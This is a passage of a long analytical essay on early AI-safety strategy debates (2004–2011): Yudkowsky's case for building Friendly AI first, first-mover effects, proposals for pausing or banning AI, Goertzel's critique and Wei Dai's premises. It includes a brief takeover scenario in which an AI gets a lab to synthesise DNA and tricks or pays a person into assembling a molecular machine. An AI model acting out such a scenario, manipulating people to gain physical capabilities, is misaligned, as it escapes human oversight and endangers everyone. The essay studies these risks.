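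Yudkowsky also warned against confident estimates of difficulty. He told Corwin that you cannot say how difficult a problem is unless you know exactly how to solve it, and that being baffled by a problem does not entitle you to guess how many people it will take. This objection applies equally to anyone who claims to know that Friendly AI is beyond human ability and to an institute that plans on being able to finish in time. Yudkowsky can still rank Friendly AI as harder than careless AI, because it has to do everything a careless AI does and meet further conditions, but nobody can determine from that ranking whether it will take ten years or two hundred.

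Corwin had doubted that a few people with little money could solve AI at all. Yudkowsky replied that one cannot defend a plan by saying that someone else's is worse. Being the best effort is not enough, he wrote, because "you have to be adequate, which is much harder". He meant this as a rebuke to a commercial project that had put safety aside, but the standard applied to his own institute too. It might well have been the most careful group in the world in 2004, but it still had no specification for the AI it intended to build. If no existing project was adequate, even the best of them should not have switched on a superintelligence.

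## The Singularity Institute's case for building Friendly AI first, 2006 to 2008

Yudkowsky had said in 2004 that being the best effort was not enough, so he still had to explain why his institute should keep trying to build a Friendly AI. He gave his fullest answer in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a book chapter he drafted by 31 August 2006, with comments from Hibbard, Goertzel and others. It appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), a collection of essays on disasters that could kill a large part of humanity.

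He thought smarter-than-human intelligence was probably the most dangerous single risk people would face, and he agreed that the only real defence against a hostile AI was not to build one. But he did not believe anyone could ensure that nobody built it.

### How many people a plan needs

Yudkowsky sorted plans for reducing a risk by how many people must cooperate. Some plans need everyone, because one defector or a small group can wreck them. Others need a majority of a legislature, of voters or of United Nations members. A local plan needs only one group with enough will, talent and money to finish a particular task.

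He called plans that need everyone's cooperation unworkable. Plans that need a majority sometimes succeed, but they take decades, and he warned that history books record the movements that changed something and omit the far larger number that failed. He thought local plans were usually the most plausible. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, he wrote, but much easier than changing the politics of the whole world.

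Speeding up a good technology is local by this test, and slowing down a dangerous one needs a majority. Halting a technology altogether "tends to require an impossible unanimous strategy". He compared building AIs to dealing cards from a pack. If a single AI can destroy humanity whatever Friendly AIs do to protect it, and no AI can stop researchers from building more, then they will eventually deal the ace of clubs, the AI that destroys humanity. Building only "capped" AIs, which choose not to grow beyond a fixed level of ability, fails for the same reason unless the capped AIs can stop other people from building uncapped ones.

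Like Hibbard's case against prohibition, the card argument is much stronger against a permanent halt than against a short one. If the chance that somebody breaks a ban and succeeds is 1 per cent a year, the ban has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. A halt that ends when people have solved the safety problem may need to last only ten years. Such a halt is closer to slowing a technology down, which Yudkowsky considered difficult but not impossible.

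He also wrote that humans cannot decide whether one defector can cause a global catastrophe, any more than they can decide the speed of light. People cannot decide what a finished AI could do, but they can affect how many groups are able to build one. If the work needs a computer that only a few governments and companies can afford, as Hibbard expected, those few can maintain a ban without anyone else's consent.

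Yudkowsky expected the number of possible defectors to grow. He joked about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. He had told Hibbard that brute force might produce an AI but not a Friendly one, and he now considered any increase in computing power a net loss. If he was right, a ban would become harder to enforce each year, which is a reason to keep it short and start it early.

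His own plan had a similar weakness. Somebody had to succeed with Friendly AI at the first attempt, before another team built an AI "to a lower standard". One careless team that finished earlier would defeat the plan, just as one defector would defeat a ban. The local plan did not ask the rest of the world to stop, but it worked only if nobody else built a dangerous AI before the institute finished.

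### Why the first AI would decide the outcome

The preference for a local plan assumes what Yudkowsky called a first-mover effect, in which the future depends mainly on the character of the first mind to pass some threshold of intelligence. For this to hold, an Unfriendly AI that gets there first must be able to wipe out humanity, and a Friendly one that does must be able to prevent hostile AIs from appearing or otherwise protect people, so that people need to succeed only once.

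Without that effect, he was much more relaxed about politics than he had been with Hibbard in 2003. If the first powerful AI could not do catastrophic damage by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs could protect people from a few bad ones, then most researchers would copy whatever worked. Legislation could require them to report publicly how they planned to keep their AIs Friendly, or penalise those whose AIs caused damage. Such laws might prevent enough mistakes, though not all of them.

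He expected sharp jumps in ability, so he doubted that the world was so forgiving. Humans became vastly more effective than other apes even though the selection pressure on their ancestors had been roughly steady. Once competent enough, an AI might also take over a huge amount of extra hardware, such as the computers on the internet.

His other reason was mathematical. Suppose that each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements. The total for each initial improvement is then 1 / (1 − 0.9994), or about 1,700, before the process stops. If each improvement instead leads to 1.0006 more, the total grows without limit. So a tiny gain in competence can make the difference between an AI that gets somewhat better and one that keeps getting better. This calculation doesn't account for speed, however, and if each round of improvement takes a year, people have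 plenty of time to notice.

Yudkowsky imagined an AI that has its own means of manufacturing about a week after it learns to predict how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes them to order, then gets somebody to mix the contents of the vials, through payment or trickery. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which builds better ones. He admitted that he had made this up, and that a mind thinking a million times faster might find a better method, since the week would seem to it like 19,500 years.

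Bayesian Investor's 2008 blog review of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* called such claims about speed implausible but described the chapter on AI as probably the most important one. The reviewer pointed out that the argument only needs whoever is first to have an important advantage, and that this depends only weakly on how fast an AI improves. This seems right, since in one of Yudkowsky's own examples two AIs are almost level and the first to get nanotechnology wins by six hours.

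He thought sharp jumps were likely but not certain, and argued for preparing for them anyway. A bridge built for trucks will also carry cars. Similarly, an AI designed to stay Friendly through very rapid growth should also stay Friendly through slow growth, but a design that is safe only when growth is slow could be fatal if growth is fast. If no jump occurred, the institute could switch to helping a majority of AIs turn out Friendly.

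That works for engineering but less well for politics. Yudkowsky says a majority movement takes decades to build, so a group that waits to see whether AI growth is slow before starting to build one may lose most of the time that slow growth gave it.

### A 747 and a bird

None of this shows that the first superhuman mind should be an AI. The 2006 draft has a separate section on why it probably would be, but Bostrom and Cirkovic's printed book has only a short paragraph on the subject. In it, Yudkowsky granted that enhancing human intelligence would make Friendly AI easier, but said that enhancement was not necessarily safer, easier, or possible to achieve sooner.

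In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) first considered the extreme case, in which someone nervous about AI would rather see people scanned into computers, neuron by neuron, and gradually upgraded to superintelligence. He argued that people able to do this would already have had the computing power and knowledge to build an AI. The most likely way to scan a brain was advanced nanotechnology, which could probably also make a desktop computer with more processing power than all living human brains combined. Researchers would have had detailed pictures of working neural circuits for years. To make the scanned mind smarter, and not merely run it, they would also have to understand how the parts of the brain produce intelligence.

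Yudkowsky compared building AI to building a 747 from scratch, and enhancing human intelligence to enlarging a living bird to the size of a 747. Building the airliner is hard, but he argued that enlarging the bird is harder, because its body works only within narrow limits and was not designed to be modified. The engineer would still have to learn aerodynamics. Vinge had thought enhancing humans would be easier because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in them. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that you cannot extend a solution you do not understand. He noted that small changes in brain chemistry can already cause schizophrenia, and wondered whether a greatly enhanced person would stay sane.

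The comparison is strong against uploading but weak against more modest methods. Yudkowsky addressed those separately, arguing that neither caffeine nor the drug piracetam will make anyone much smarter than Einstein. He suggested that if a technique does not produce a mind smarter than any human's, the effort might be better spent finding an extremely clever living person to work on the problem.

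But this assumes that the number of such people hardly matters. The institute had been appealing for bright programmers since 2003, and the field had only a handful of workers. A method that produced a thousand researchers as capable as the institute's best could have changed the field's prospects without exceeding any upper limit on intelligence, so the comparison to enlarging a bird to the size of an airliner would not apply.

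He also had practical objections to enhancing human intelligence. Regulators might not approve the experiments, and even geniuses take years to learn their subject. An enhanced person might also be dangerous, perhaps "creative enough to build their own recursively self-improving AI". He conceded that a kind human already has all the moral complexity that an AI's makers would have to supply. But he argued that engineers can design an AI from the start to remain stable while it improves itself, whereas the human brain did not evolve to remain stable under such changes.

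### When holding back would help

Yudkowsky then considered the proposal most relevant to a pause, that people should deliberately not work on Friendly AI while others enhance human intelligence. He rejected this strategy because it would fail catastrophically if enhancement took longer than AI. He wrote that waiting does no harm if AI is much harder than enhancement, but that if AI is easier, "the wait could be fatal". He concluded that holding back could help only in a relatively small range of scenarios, and would make no difference or do damage in a much larger range.

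His two alternatives differ in whether AI or enhancement comes first. Combining them with a second question, how much harder Friendly AI is to build than carelessly designed AI, gives four cases.

| | Friendly AI is only a little harder than Unfriendly AI | Friendly AI is far harder than Unfriendly AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is easier than enhancement** | Present-day researchers may succeed in time. Holding back throws away that chance and could be fatal. | Present-day researchers probably fail, because a careless project finishes first. Holding back does not save anyone either, unless somebody also slows AI or speeds up enhancement. |
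| **AI is harder than enhancement** | Enhanced people arrive in time to do the work. Holding back does little harm. | Enhanced people are the best hope. Holding back does little harm, and it helps if early work would have brought an unsafe AI closer. |

Waiting makes the outcome much worse in only one of these cases, where AI comes before enhancement and Friendly AI is within reach of the people now alive. Yudkowsky gives too little weight to the case where AI comes first and Friendly AI is far out of reach. Waiting could be fatal there, but so could working, and the institute's efforts would help very little. Someone who thinks this case likely should ask what could make enhancement arrive before AI. They should also ask whether research on Friendly AI gives away ideas that careless developers can use, since even a small harm matters a lot when the expected benefit is close to zero. Wei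 Dai made this the centre of his reply in 2011.

The order of arrival is also not fixed. Elsewhere in the chapter, Yudkowsky gave much the same advice as Bostrom about changing the order in which technologies arrive, within the limits of what people could realistically speed up or slow down. If enhancement is likely to arrive ten years after AI, delaying AI by fifteen years moves the world from the top row of the table to the bottom one. He thought people might not be able to shift the timing that much when one technology is naturally far easier than the other. That is a good reply if the gap is a century, but he did not estimate the gap.

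He had considered the objection that the problem was too hard to attempt yet, and that people who tried now would fail or produce something worse than ignorance. He called this worth worrying about, but answered that the necessary knowledge seemed to exist already, scattered across fields such as decision theory, evolutionary psychology and probability theory. At the end of the chapter he added that stars and living things had also once looked like permanent mysteries, and that "mere fallible humans" could succeed at Friendly AI.

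The history of science supports him only in part. Generations of biologists got the nature of life wrong, but the next generation could still try. In Friendly AI, by his own account, somebody has to be right the first time, before a deadline that nobody knows. A few pages earlier he had asked how a medieval peasant was supposed to invent a cure for tuberculosis, and had answered that natural challenges are not matched to our skill. A better plan for the coming year would not have helped the peasant, who would have needed several centuries.

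Yudkowsky was much less sure about enhancement than his 747 analogy suggests. He was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancement. He thought there might be a way to augment people that was easier and safer than AI and also powerful enough to matter, in which case, he wrote, "I may switch jobs". He would be pleasantly surprised if augmented humans built a Friendly AI before anyone else. But he told those who hoped for this to work on speeding up enhancement, because he would be hard to persuade to slow down.

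### His own folly and other people's

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), posted on Overcoming Bias on 30 September 2008, describes how Yudkowsky stopped after looking back, in late 2002, at the AI proposals he had made in 1997 and realizing that they would have been disastrous if anyone had carried them out. He refuses to say that he almost destroyed the world, because that would flatter him by implying he had been important enough to do it. He also refuses to excuse himself on the ground that he never had any code to run, because he had intended to write the code and run it.

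He realised that he had to say he was not ready and did not know how to do it yet. In his field these were expensive words. Lay audiences and other researchers respected people who had code, or who would write some as soon as they had money, and he thought they had no place for somebody who was still trying to find out what he would need to know. (Goertzel commented that this was simply theoretical AI research, which a fair share of academic AI researchers already did.)

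The essay contains a rule that would stop nearly all work on superintelligence if everyone followed it. Yudkowsky wrote that someone as ignorant as he had been in 1997 could have been saved only by refusing to proceed "until I know positively that the ground is safe". Clever arguments for stepping on ground that may hide a landmine do not change whether a mine is there.

Developers usually answered that if they delayed to work on safety, projects that did not care about safety would beat them. Yudkowsky had once said the same. He now suspected that people who said it could vividly imagine a rival's success in the newspapers but did not really believe that their own mistake could kill six billion people. This plausibly explains why the argument is so popular, but it does not show that the argument is wrong, since a careless rival can kill everyone whatever a careful developer feels about it.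 Carl Shulman, who also wrote on AI risk with Yudkowsky, conceded in the comments that this kind of reasoning was not mistaken in itself, but said it goes wrong when people apply it in a biased way.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, understood the plan to be that Yudkowsky would first find an extremely robust solution to Friendliness and only then build a powerful AI. Legg expected anyone who worked on Friendliness without a concrete design for an AI to miss important things. He also thought solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the institute would probably lose.

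Yudkowsky replied that research on Friendliness was research on AI itself, with a large part of the possible designs ruled out as unstable, and that Friendliness couldn't be added to a finished machine as a module. Legg answered that his objection still held, because one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods, was unlikely to affect the future at all. He wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, whoever built it. If somebody was going to switch one on, he wanted to lower the chance that it would kill everyone, even if only from almost certain to probable.

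Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, objected that safety was such a small target that a near miss was as bad as a wide one. He rejected adding precautions to an AI that nobody understood and hoping they would work. He did not demand certainty, however, and would count a plan that its authors *knew* to have a 1 per cent chance of success as a design for a Friendly AI. He thought they should use it if disaster was otherwise 99.9 per cent likely.

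The blogger Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, put the question in a form that allows a calculation. A careful team should continue its safety research until the last moment at which it can still win, so when is that? Let *q* be the probability that its AI would be safe if it launched today, *q′* the probability after another year of research, and *h* the chance that a careless rival launches a fatal AI during that year. Launching now succeeds with probability *q* and waiting succeeds with probability (1 − *h*) × *q′*, so waiting is better when

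*q′* > *q* / (1 − *h*)

With *h* at 5 per cent and *q* at 20 per cent, a year's work has to raise the chance of safety to just over 21 per cent. With *h* at 50 per cent, the work has to raise that chance to 40 per cent. If *q* is zero, the team loses nothing by waiting, however close its rivals are.

Legg and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about *q*. Legg thought partial precautions gave a developer some real chance, while Yudkowsky thought the chance was negligible until the theory was complete. He described the problem as a blank wall, equally hard however much time anybody has. But the formula also gives a reason to reduce *h*. Persuading or forcing rivals to slow down makes it less risky for the careful team to take its time, and the harder the problem is, the more time the team needs. Yudkowsky advised ignoring rivals and time pressure entirely, because he thought nobody could see what the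 problem required while watching them.

Another commenter, Dynamically Linked, asked whether Yudkowsky, when he changed his mind, had gone back far enough to reconsider whether AI was the right route at all. The commenter quoted a message of 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see organisations pursue human enhancement. He offered to give them all his ideas if someone found at least a hundred million dollars a year and a way round the legal problems with the US Food and Drug Administration. The obstacles he gave in that message were money and law, not the difficulty of improving the brain. He later used the same sum in the chapter as an example of what a local plan could hope to raise, though as a total rather than a yearly budget.

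### Whether the institute meant to build it

Wei Dai's criticism assumes that the institute planned to build a superintelligence itself. When the dispute reopened in 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that this had been the plan. His doubt is reasonable, since the institute was not building an AI in 2008 and some of its publications describe a much broader purpose. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, which a group can do by publishing research without ever building anything.

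Most of the evidence still suggests that the institute intended to build Friendly AI. Until 2006, it stated on its tax forms that its purpose was to create one, and Yudkowsky wrote in the chapter that his strategy focused on making sure the *first* AI was Friendly. He wrote there only that "someone" must do this, but a talk posted in 2011 included the line "'Someone' is us".

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky challenged readers to name anyone else who said all three of these things: that they intended to build a general AI, that they could not yet do so because they did not know some particular thing, and that they were trying to find it out. The challenge implies that he said all three of himself. In the comments he explained that his past failures had kept him from writing code "as yet", and that he had begun preparing for the possibility that someone else would have to take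 over.

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky protested that he had never wanted programmers to put their own values into a Friendly AI. "The good guys" would set it up to work out what the whole human species would want on reflection, as in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). This answers the charge that the builders meant to impose their own morality on everyone, but it assumes that someone would build the AI and would act for everyone in doing so.

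The ambition continued after 2008. In October 2013, Yudkowsky said in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* that civilisation was not handling AI friendliness on its own, "so our mission: just go do it". He may have meant solving the theoretical problems, since the next steps he listed were to describe open problems, gather people who could work on them and find the money. But he also spoke of plotting all the problems "between here and there", which suggests that he saw the theory as a route to something else.

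Habryka's doubt is therefore stronger about the timing than about the goal. When Samantha Atkins asked in 2008 whether any human could be completely certain that a design would not destroy humanity, Yudkowsky said he was not asking for certainty. He wanted a precise statement of what Friendliness meant, a mathematical proof that the AI would start out Friendly if its chips worked properly, and a theory of what would happen when it rewrote itself. He had none of these in 2008, so by his own rule the institute could not start building. It also had no plan for making anyone else wait.

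## LessWrong in 2009 and 2010: whether to tell AI researchers to stop

In January 2010, when LessWrong was less than a year old, a post there called *Advice for AI makers* invited suggestions for people who were going to write AI programs anyway. Its author called "don't do it" vital advice but thought it unlikely that anyone would follow it. Any other advice carried a risk, because a programmer who heard how to build an AI more safely might conclude that a careful person could go ahead.

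In the discussion, Yudkowsky estimated that Friendly AI would take several geniuses decades of work, and that general AI was hard enough to keep careless people from succeeding for now. If both estimates were right, the difficulty of AI had the same effect as a ban, without anyone having to enforce it. But nobody could make that effect last longer, and Yudkowsky himself expected faster computers to make up for a lack of understanding. His first estimate is also hard to reconcile with his 2004 warning to Corwin against such guesses.

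Wei Dai complained in the same thread that the institute's ties to AI builders such as Ben Goertzel undercut its warning. *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010) describes those ties. In 2008 the institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente, jointly provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source project to build a general AI. Goertzel became the institute's Director of Research in title, but OpenCog was the only research he directed there. By October 2010 he had given up the title but was still an adviser. Outsiders who learned that the institute had helped pay for a general AI project could reasonably doubt that it was sincere in warning that a careless general AI would kill everyone.

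### When the institute should ask for a ban

Another LessWrong discussion that year considered whether the institute might be doing more harm than good. One participant described a scenario in which it would be. In this scenario, Friendly AI is impossible, so humanity's only hope is to avoid superhuman AI altogether, and AIs improve themselves slowly enough for people to have some chance of doing so. An almost Friendly AI is also more dangerous than an obviously hostile one, because people are less likely to destroy it in time. A group that tried to build a Friendly AI and nearly succeeded would therefore make things worse.

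A second commenter replied that a sane version of the institute would then work this out, "produce documents that argue the case, and try to promote the ban on AI". The commenter thought Friendly AI was possible in principle but might be harder than "for humanity to grow up for itself", and described a Friendly AI as a device for producing good outcomes and humanity as an existing but slow one. If people can't build a much better device, the commenter argued, they should let the future unfold and guard it against known dangers, including AIs with arbitrary goals.

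Somebody else objected, jokingly, that God might strike us down just for thinking about Friendly AI. The serious point was that anyone can make a plan look harmful by imagining an unlikely set of circumstances in which it would do harm. If the three suppositions are independent and each has an even chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in eight.

But the case for a ban does not need all three. The danger of an almost Friendly AI counts against the institute's own research and has little to do with whether governments should stop everybody else's. Friendly AI also need not be impossible, only out of reach of the people now working on it in the time they have. Yudkowsky came fairly close to saying so when he estimated that it would take several geniuses and several decades. The case still depends on whether a ban could last long enough to be useful.

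### A charge of inconsistency

James Hughes, a sociologist at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank, accused the Singularity Institute's supporters of not acting on their beliefs. In a message to a mailing list on 11 July 2010, he described a subculture in which half the members expected AI to solve all of mankind's problems and the other half were about 75 per cent certain that it would annihilate everyone. He said the fearful half still invited the optimists to its conferences and gave them standing ovations. He was amazed that people with such fears were not "waging desperate politico-military struggle" to stop the research.

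A LessWrong user who had answered Hughes on the list suggested that the institute was deliberately staying on good terms with AI builders, because they would disclose less about their work if it antagonized them. The user also thought the institute might be keeping a low profile until it had more power. Such a strategy could explain the institute's politeness, but it would also make it hard for an outsider to tell whether a group was quietly preparing to stop AI or had no such intention.

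Others on LessWrong argued about whether trying to stop AI would help. One put the chance of death by AI at 75 per cent or more but still called an attempt to prevent AI indefinitely "utter folly", because it would fail in the long term. Another replied that even a little extra time could let a Friendly AI project finish first, so people should suppress any rival research that was close to success. A third thought a ban would delay AI by a few years but raise the chance of extinction from 75 per cent to near certainty. The commenter did not explain the higher figure in the comment, but perhaps expected the people who broke the ban to be the least careful.

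The reply to this was the most detailed case for a ban in the exchange. The commenter argued that a serious global ban would make it harder to communicate, collaborate, recruit and raise money. Existing AI researchers worked openly, so the authorities could easily keep track of them, and illegal projects would have to rely on beginners. The commenter could imagine a ban lasting ten years, and similar political effort greatly speeding up a project to upload human minds. The commenter who had predicted near certain extinction conceded that uploads might then have a better chance of solving Friendly AI.

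Another participant pointed out that a ban would also give humanity ten more years in which to go extinct some other way. That risk is real but small compared with the stakes in the argument. The formula for Scott Alexander's question about when to launch applies here too. If the chance of surviving AI is 25 per cent without a ban, and the chance of some other fatal disaster during the ban is 5 per cent, ten years of work would only have to raise the chance of surviving AI to a little over 26 per cent for the ban to improve humanity's overall odds, provided that the ban holds.

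The commenter who defended the ban did not expect one, thinking that people would support it only when the threat was so close that a ban would be "worse than worthless". Someone else asked how anyone would define AI research, and expected the work to become much easier as computers improved and scientists learned more about the brain. Nobody fully answered either point.

It is also doubtful that the institute could have persuaded the public. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, another LessWrong post, argued that donations to the institute were making matters worse, because its staff made claims that outsiders did not believe and so discredited the subject of existential risk. Carl Shulman thought the institute had done some damage of this kind but more good on balance. Neither claim was based on measurements. Still, a call to ban AI would have sounded far stranger in 2010 than most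 of what the institute was already saying, and the people making it would have had little credibility.

### Goertzel's reply to being told to stop

In the autumn of 2010, Goertzel received the kind of advice that AI makers were expected to ignore. After he wrote on his blog about his AI project, many readers influenced by the institute commented that building such a machine without a proof of its safety amounted to killing everybody. One of them, who he thought probably had no direct connection with the institute, compared it to committing the Holocaust. Others wrote to him privately, and he answered on 29 October.

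Goertzel called the belief behind these messages the institute's "Scary Idea". According to this idea, anyone who advances towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. AGI means a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's. Goertzel accepted that AGI, like nanotechnology and biotechnology, could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but he disagreed that this was "highly likely". He added that Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil all knew the institute's views and did not accept the idea either.

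Although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, he had never found the argument set out clearly, so he put it together himself from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI that starts with roughly human values will probably soon lose them.
3. Once an AI is intelligent enough, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
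4. A hard takeoff that does not begin from a provably Friendly design will very probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion made sense if the premises were true. He found the first reasonably plausible, though he thought great intelligence might bring some fellow feeling. He rejected the second because human values have changed throughout history and taken many forms without collapsing. On the third, he thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely until some AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress towards that level to be fairly gradual. He had no strong sense of the odds that the fourth was true and expected to learn them by experimenting with early systems.

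His answer to the second premise is weak. Human values have survived many changes of culture, but always in human brains, so this is little evidence that they would survive in a program that rewrites itself. A LessWrong commenter also thought he had misunderstood the worry. The commenter wrote that the main difficulty was getting anything like human values into the machine in the first place, because most AGI programmers underestimated how complex those values were and settled for "hacky" solutions.

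In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky expected researchers with shallow insight to build an AI that changed itself haphazardly, so its goals might shift along the way. His account does not depend on picking minds at random. The AI would eventually become clever enough to guarantee that further changes preserved its goals, and whatever goals it had by then would be permanent. A Friendly AI would need such a guarantee from the start, one that held through a billion successive changes. If each change had an independent chance of corrupting the goals, that chance would have to be below about 0.7 in a billion for the goals to be more likely than not to survive. Testing could hardly establish such a low error rate, which helps explain why he wanted a proof.

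### Trade with a superintelligence

LessWrong readers discussed the essay at length in a thread that reused its title, *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010). Much of the discussion relevant to the first premise was about empathy. One commenter argued that intelligence beyond a certain point requires empathy, because an AI that destroyed humanity would give up endless opportunities for cooperation for a small immediate gain. When asked how much empathy he had for an *E. coli* bacterium, he said he had none because he couldn't cooperate with one.

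Others used the economic law of comparative advantage to argue that an AI would gain from cooperating with humans. Even if an AI does everything better than people do, it cannot do everything at once, so it can gain by concentrating on the work at which its lead is greatest and trading with humans for the rest. But two commenters noticed that the law only compares trading with someone to leaving them alone. A superintelligence might instead take its trading partner apart and use the material to build a better one. It might also take more effort to explain a request to slow human minds and wait for the result than to do the job itself.

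This is a good reply to the hope that self-interest would make an AI kind, but it doesn't show that the AI would be hostile. A commenter observed that even if every combination of intelligence and empathy is possible, some are much less likely than others. Engineers don't choose designs at random, so the risk from Goertzel's project depends on what kind of mind his methods would tend to produce. Neither side had evidence about that from a working system.

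The top comment made a different argument. Its writer saw no way to stop political parties from chasing publicity, companies from chasing money without creating value, or governments from chasing growth figures, and asked how people who cannot control these less-than-human optimisers would control a superhuman one. Another reader asked for an essay on the point, ideally for the institute to publish. But the same observation weakens the case for a ban, because companies and governments that pursue the wrong targets would have to obey and enforce it.

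### What follows if nobody has a proof

Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a mathematical computer applies to a physical one only if current physics is right, and physicists revise their theories. Nobody knew how to turn "safety" or "Friendliness" into a goal precise enough for a proof, and he called coherent extrapolated volition "incredibly infeasible". He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might lead to a provably safe AGI, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical. Even so, he believed it was closer to that goal than anything the institute had made public.

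The institute had no proof either. Yudkowsky had admitted this in 2008, and in January 2010 he estimated that one was decades away. The two sides therefore agreed on what was known but disagreed about what people should do in the meantime. Yudkowsky's rule was to build nothing until the theory was complete. Goertzel thought this meant halting development until somebody solved "ill-defined, likely-unsolvable" problems, which in practice meant forever, and he rejected the rule for that reason.

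Which of them was right depends on how dangerous an unproven AGI is, not on how hard the proof is. If engineers cannot calculate whether a bridge will stand, it may still stand or it may fall. If Goertzel was right about proofs and the institute was right about the danger, nobody should build an unproven AGI. The commenter on bans wanted a sane institute to campaign for a ban in very nearly that case. Goertzel partly recognized this, writing that anyone who fully accepted the Scary Idea should neither work on practical AGI projects nor publish theories of how to build AGI. He said this was why the institute's researchers did no practical AGI work.

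His alternative was to build early systems such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and to study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Once scientists had a solid theory, humanity could decide together what to do next. It might create a superhuman AI, "pause AGI development because of the risks", or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and keep dangerous technologies in check.

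So Goertzel's plan included a pause after the experiments. Whether that is soon enough depends on whether AGI would approach human level gradually, as he believed, and whether early systems would reveal the danger. Yudkowsky had argued against Hibbard in 2003 that a badly designed AI could behave well as long as it was weak. Goertzel also wrote that the human race was not going to halt technological progress voluntarily, and he did not explain why it would become more willing to do so once products such as robot butlers were on sale.

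He had a strong reason for not stopping early. People were dying every day of diseases that he expected AGI to help cure, and he said that anyone who held it back because of speculative fears was "killing my grandma". The institute accepted that such deaths mattered. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with points on which the institute's executive director and its critic agreed. The first is that involuntary death is bad and that the right technology can avoid it.

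A rough calculation shows how strong the grandmother argument is. About 55 million people died each year at the time, out of nearly seven billion. If AGI would end all these deaths at once, and only people already alive count, then about 0.8 per cent of them would die during a year's delay. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of killing everyone by more than 0.8 of a percentage point. A ten-year delay would have to lower the risk by about eight points. Somebody who put the risk at 75 per cent could easily believe that a well-used decade would do this, but Goertzel thought the risk was much lower and so had no reason to believe it.

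### Whose pause, and how long

Nobody in these exchanges made a proposal specific enough to accept or refuse. Goertzel's critics told one programmer to stop. The commenter on bans told the institute what to campaign for in a hypothetical case, and Hughes asked why its supporters were not fighting everybody. None of them said which governments or laboratories would have to agree first, or whether Friendly AI research would continue while other work stopped.

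Only one commenter suggested a length for a ban, saying that ten years was not hard to imagine. That figure was not based on how long the safety problem would take to solve. If Yudkowsky was right that several geniuses needed decades, a ten-year ban would end before they finished. A halt until somebody found a proof might never end if Goertzel was right.

Uploading was the only suggestion for using the time a ban would provide on something other than more of the same research. If better minds could do in a few years what the existing researchers could not do in several decades, the ban might not have to last longer than the original estimate. But it would have to last until uploads existed, and nobody in the thread tried to estimate when that would be.

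## Wei Dai's 2011 argument for delaying AI until people are more capable

Wei Dai argued in a short LessWrong post, "Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies", that people should try to delay AI until much more capable researchers existed to work on it. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates the post to 13 July 2011. The wait would end when a generation of those researchers had grown up, whereas the length of the ten-year ban that LessWrong readers discussed in 2010 was not based on how long anyone needed.

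### Working backwards from survival

A week earlier he had posted an outline of ways the Singularity might not be a complete disaster. He imagined taking every future in which humanity or its values survive and tracing how it came about. He thought people should do this before asking which future to aim for.

He sorted these futures by which technology arrives first. If uploads come first, they might make themselves superintelligent and take over the world, take over as a tightly coordinated group and build a Friendly AI at leisure, or keep competing with nobody in charge. If intelligence amplification comes first, a government might clone a million copies of John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing. Parents might choose better genes for their children, or people might use drugs or connect their brains to computers. If an AI written from scratch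 comes first, the builder could be anything from a small organisation to an international project, working openly or in secret, and the good result could come from planning or from luck.

This outline includes the Singularity Institute's plan, in which a small organisation writes an AI from scratch with planned Friendliness. The outline makes that choice seem to need a defence, but it isn't evidence that the institute chose badly, because Wei Dai gave no probabilities.

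One commenter rejected the scheme because people already use machines to amplify their intelligence and will continue to. The commenter wrote that a human with a robot army is not very different from a robot army. Wei Dai replied that the order could still matter. He proposed asking how far humans had risen above their ordinary level by the time machines overtook them in total intelligence, power and wealth. He also added a category for AI and amplification that develop together. The commenter had a point about any plan to amplify people with clever software, since the software might itself be the dangerous technology, a problem that cloning people or choosing embryos does not have.

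### The premises

In the second post, Wei Dai asked in which direction "we" (the institute, LessWrong and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford) should nudge the future. He preferred this to asking what quest would save the world, which he took to be Yudkowsky's framing. He worried that thinking about quests brings out people's wish to impress others more than their ability to plan.

His argument has five premises:

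1. Sooner or later humanity will want at least one Friendly superintelligence, either an AI or an improved human mind. Without one, an unfriendly superintelligence will probably arise eventually, or civilisation will collapse.
2. There is a minimum level of intelligence below which people have a negligible chance of building a Friendly AI.
3. Humans seem at best barely intelligent enough to build an Unfriendly superintelligence.
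4. It would be surprising if the minimum for Friendly AI turned out to be the same as the minimum for Unfriendly AI.
5. The risk that people trying to build a Friendly AI will cause an Unfriendly one first rises with their intelligence and then falls.

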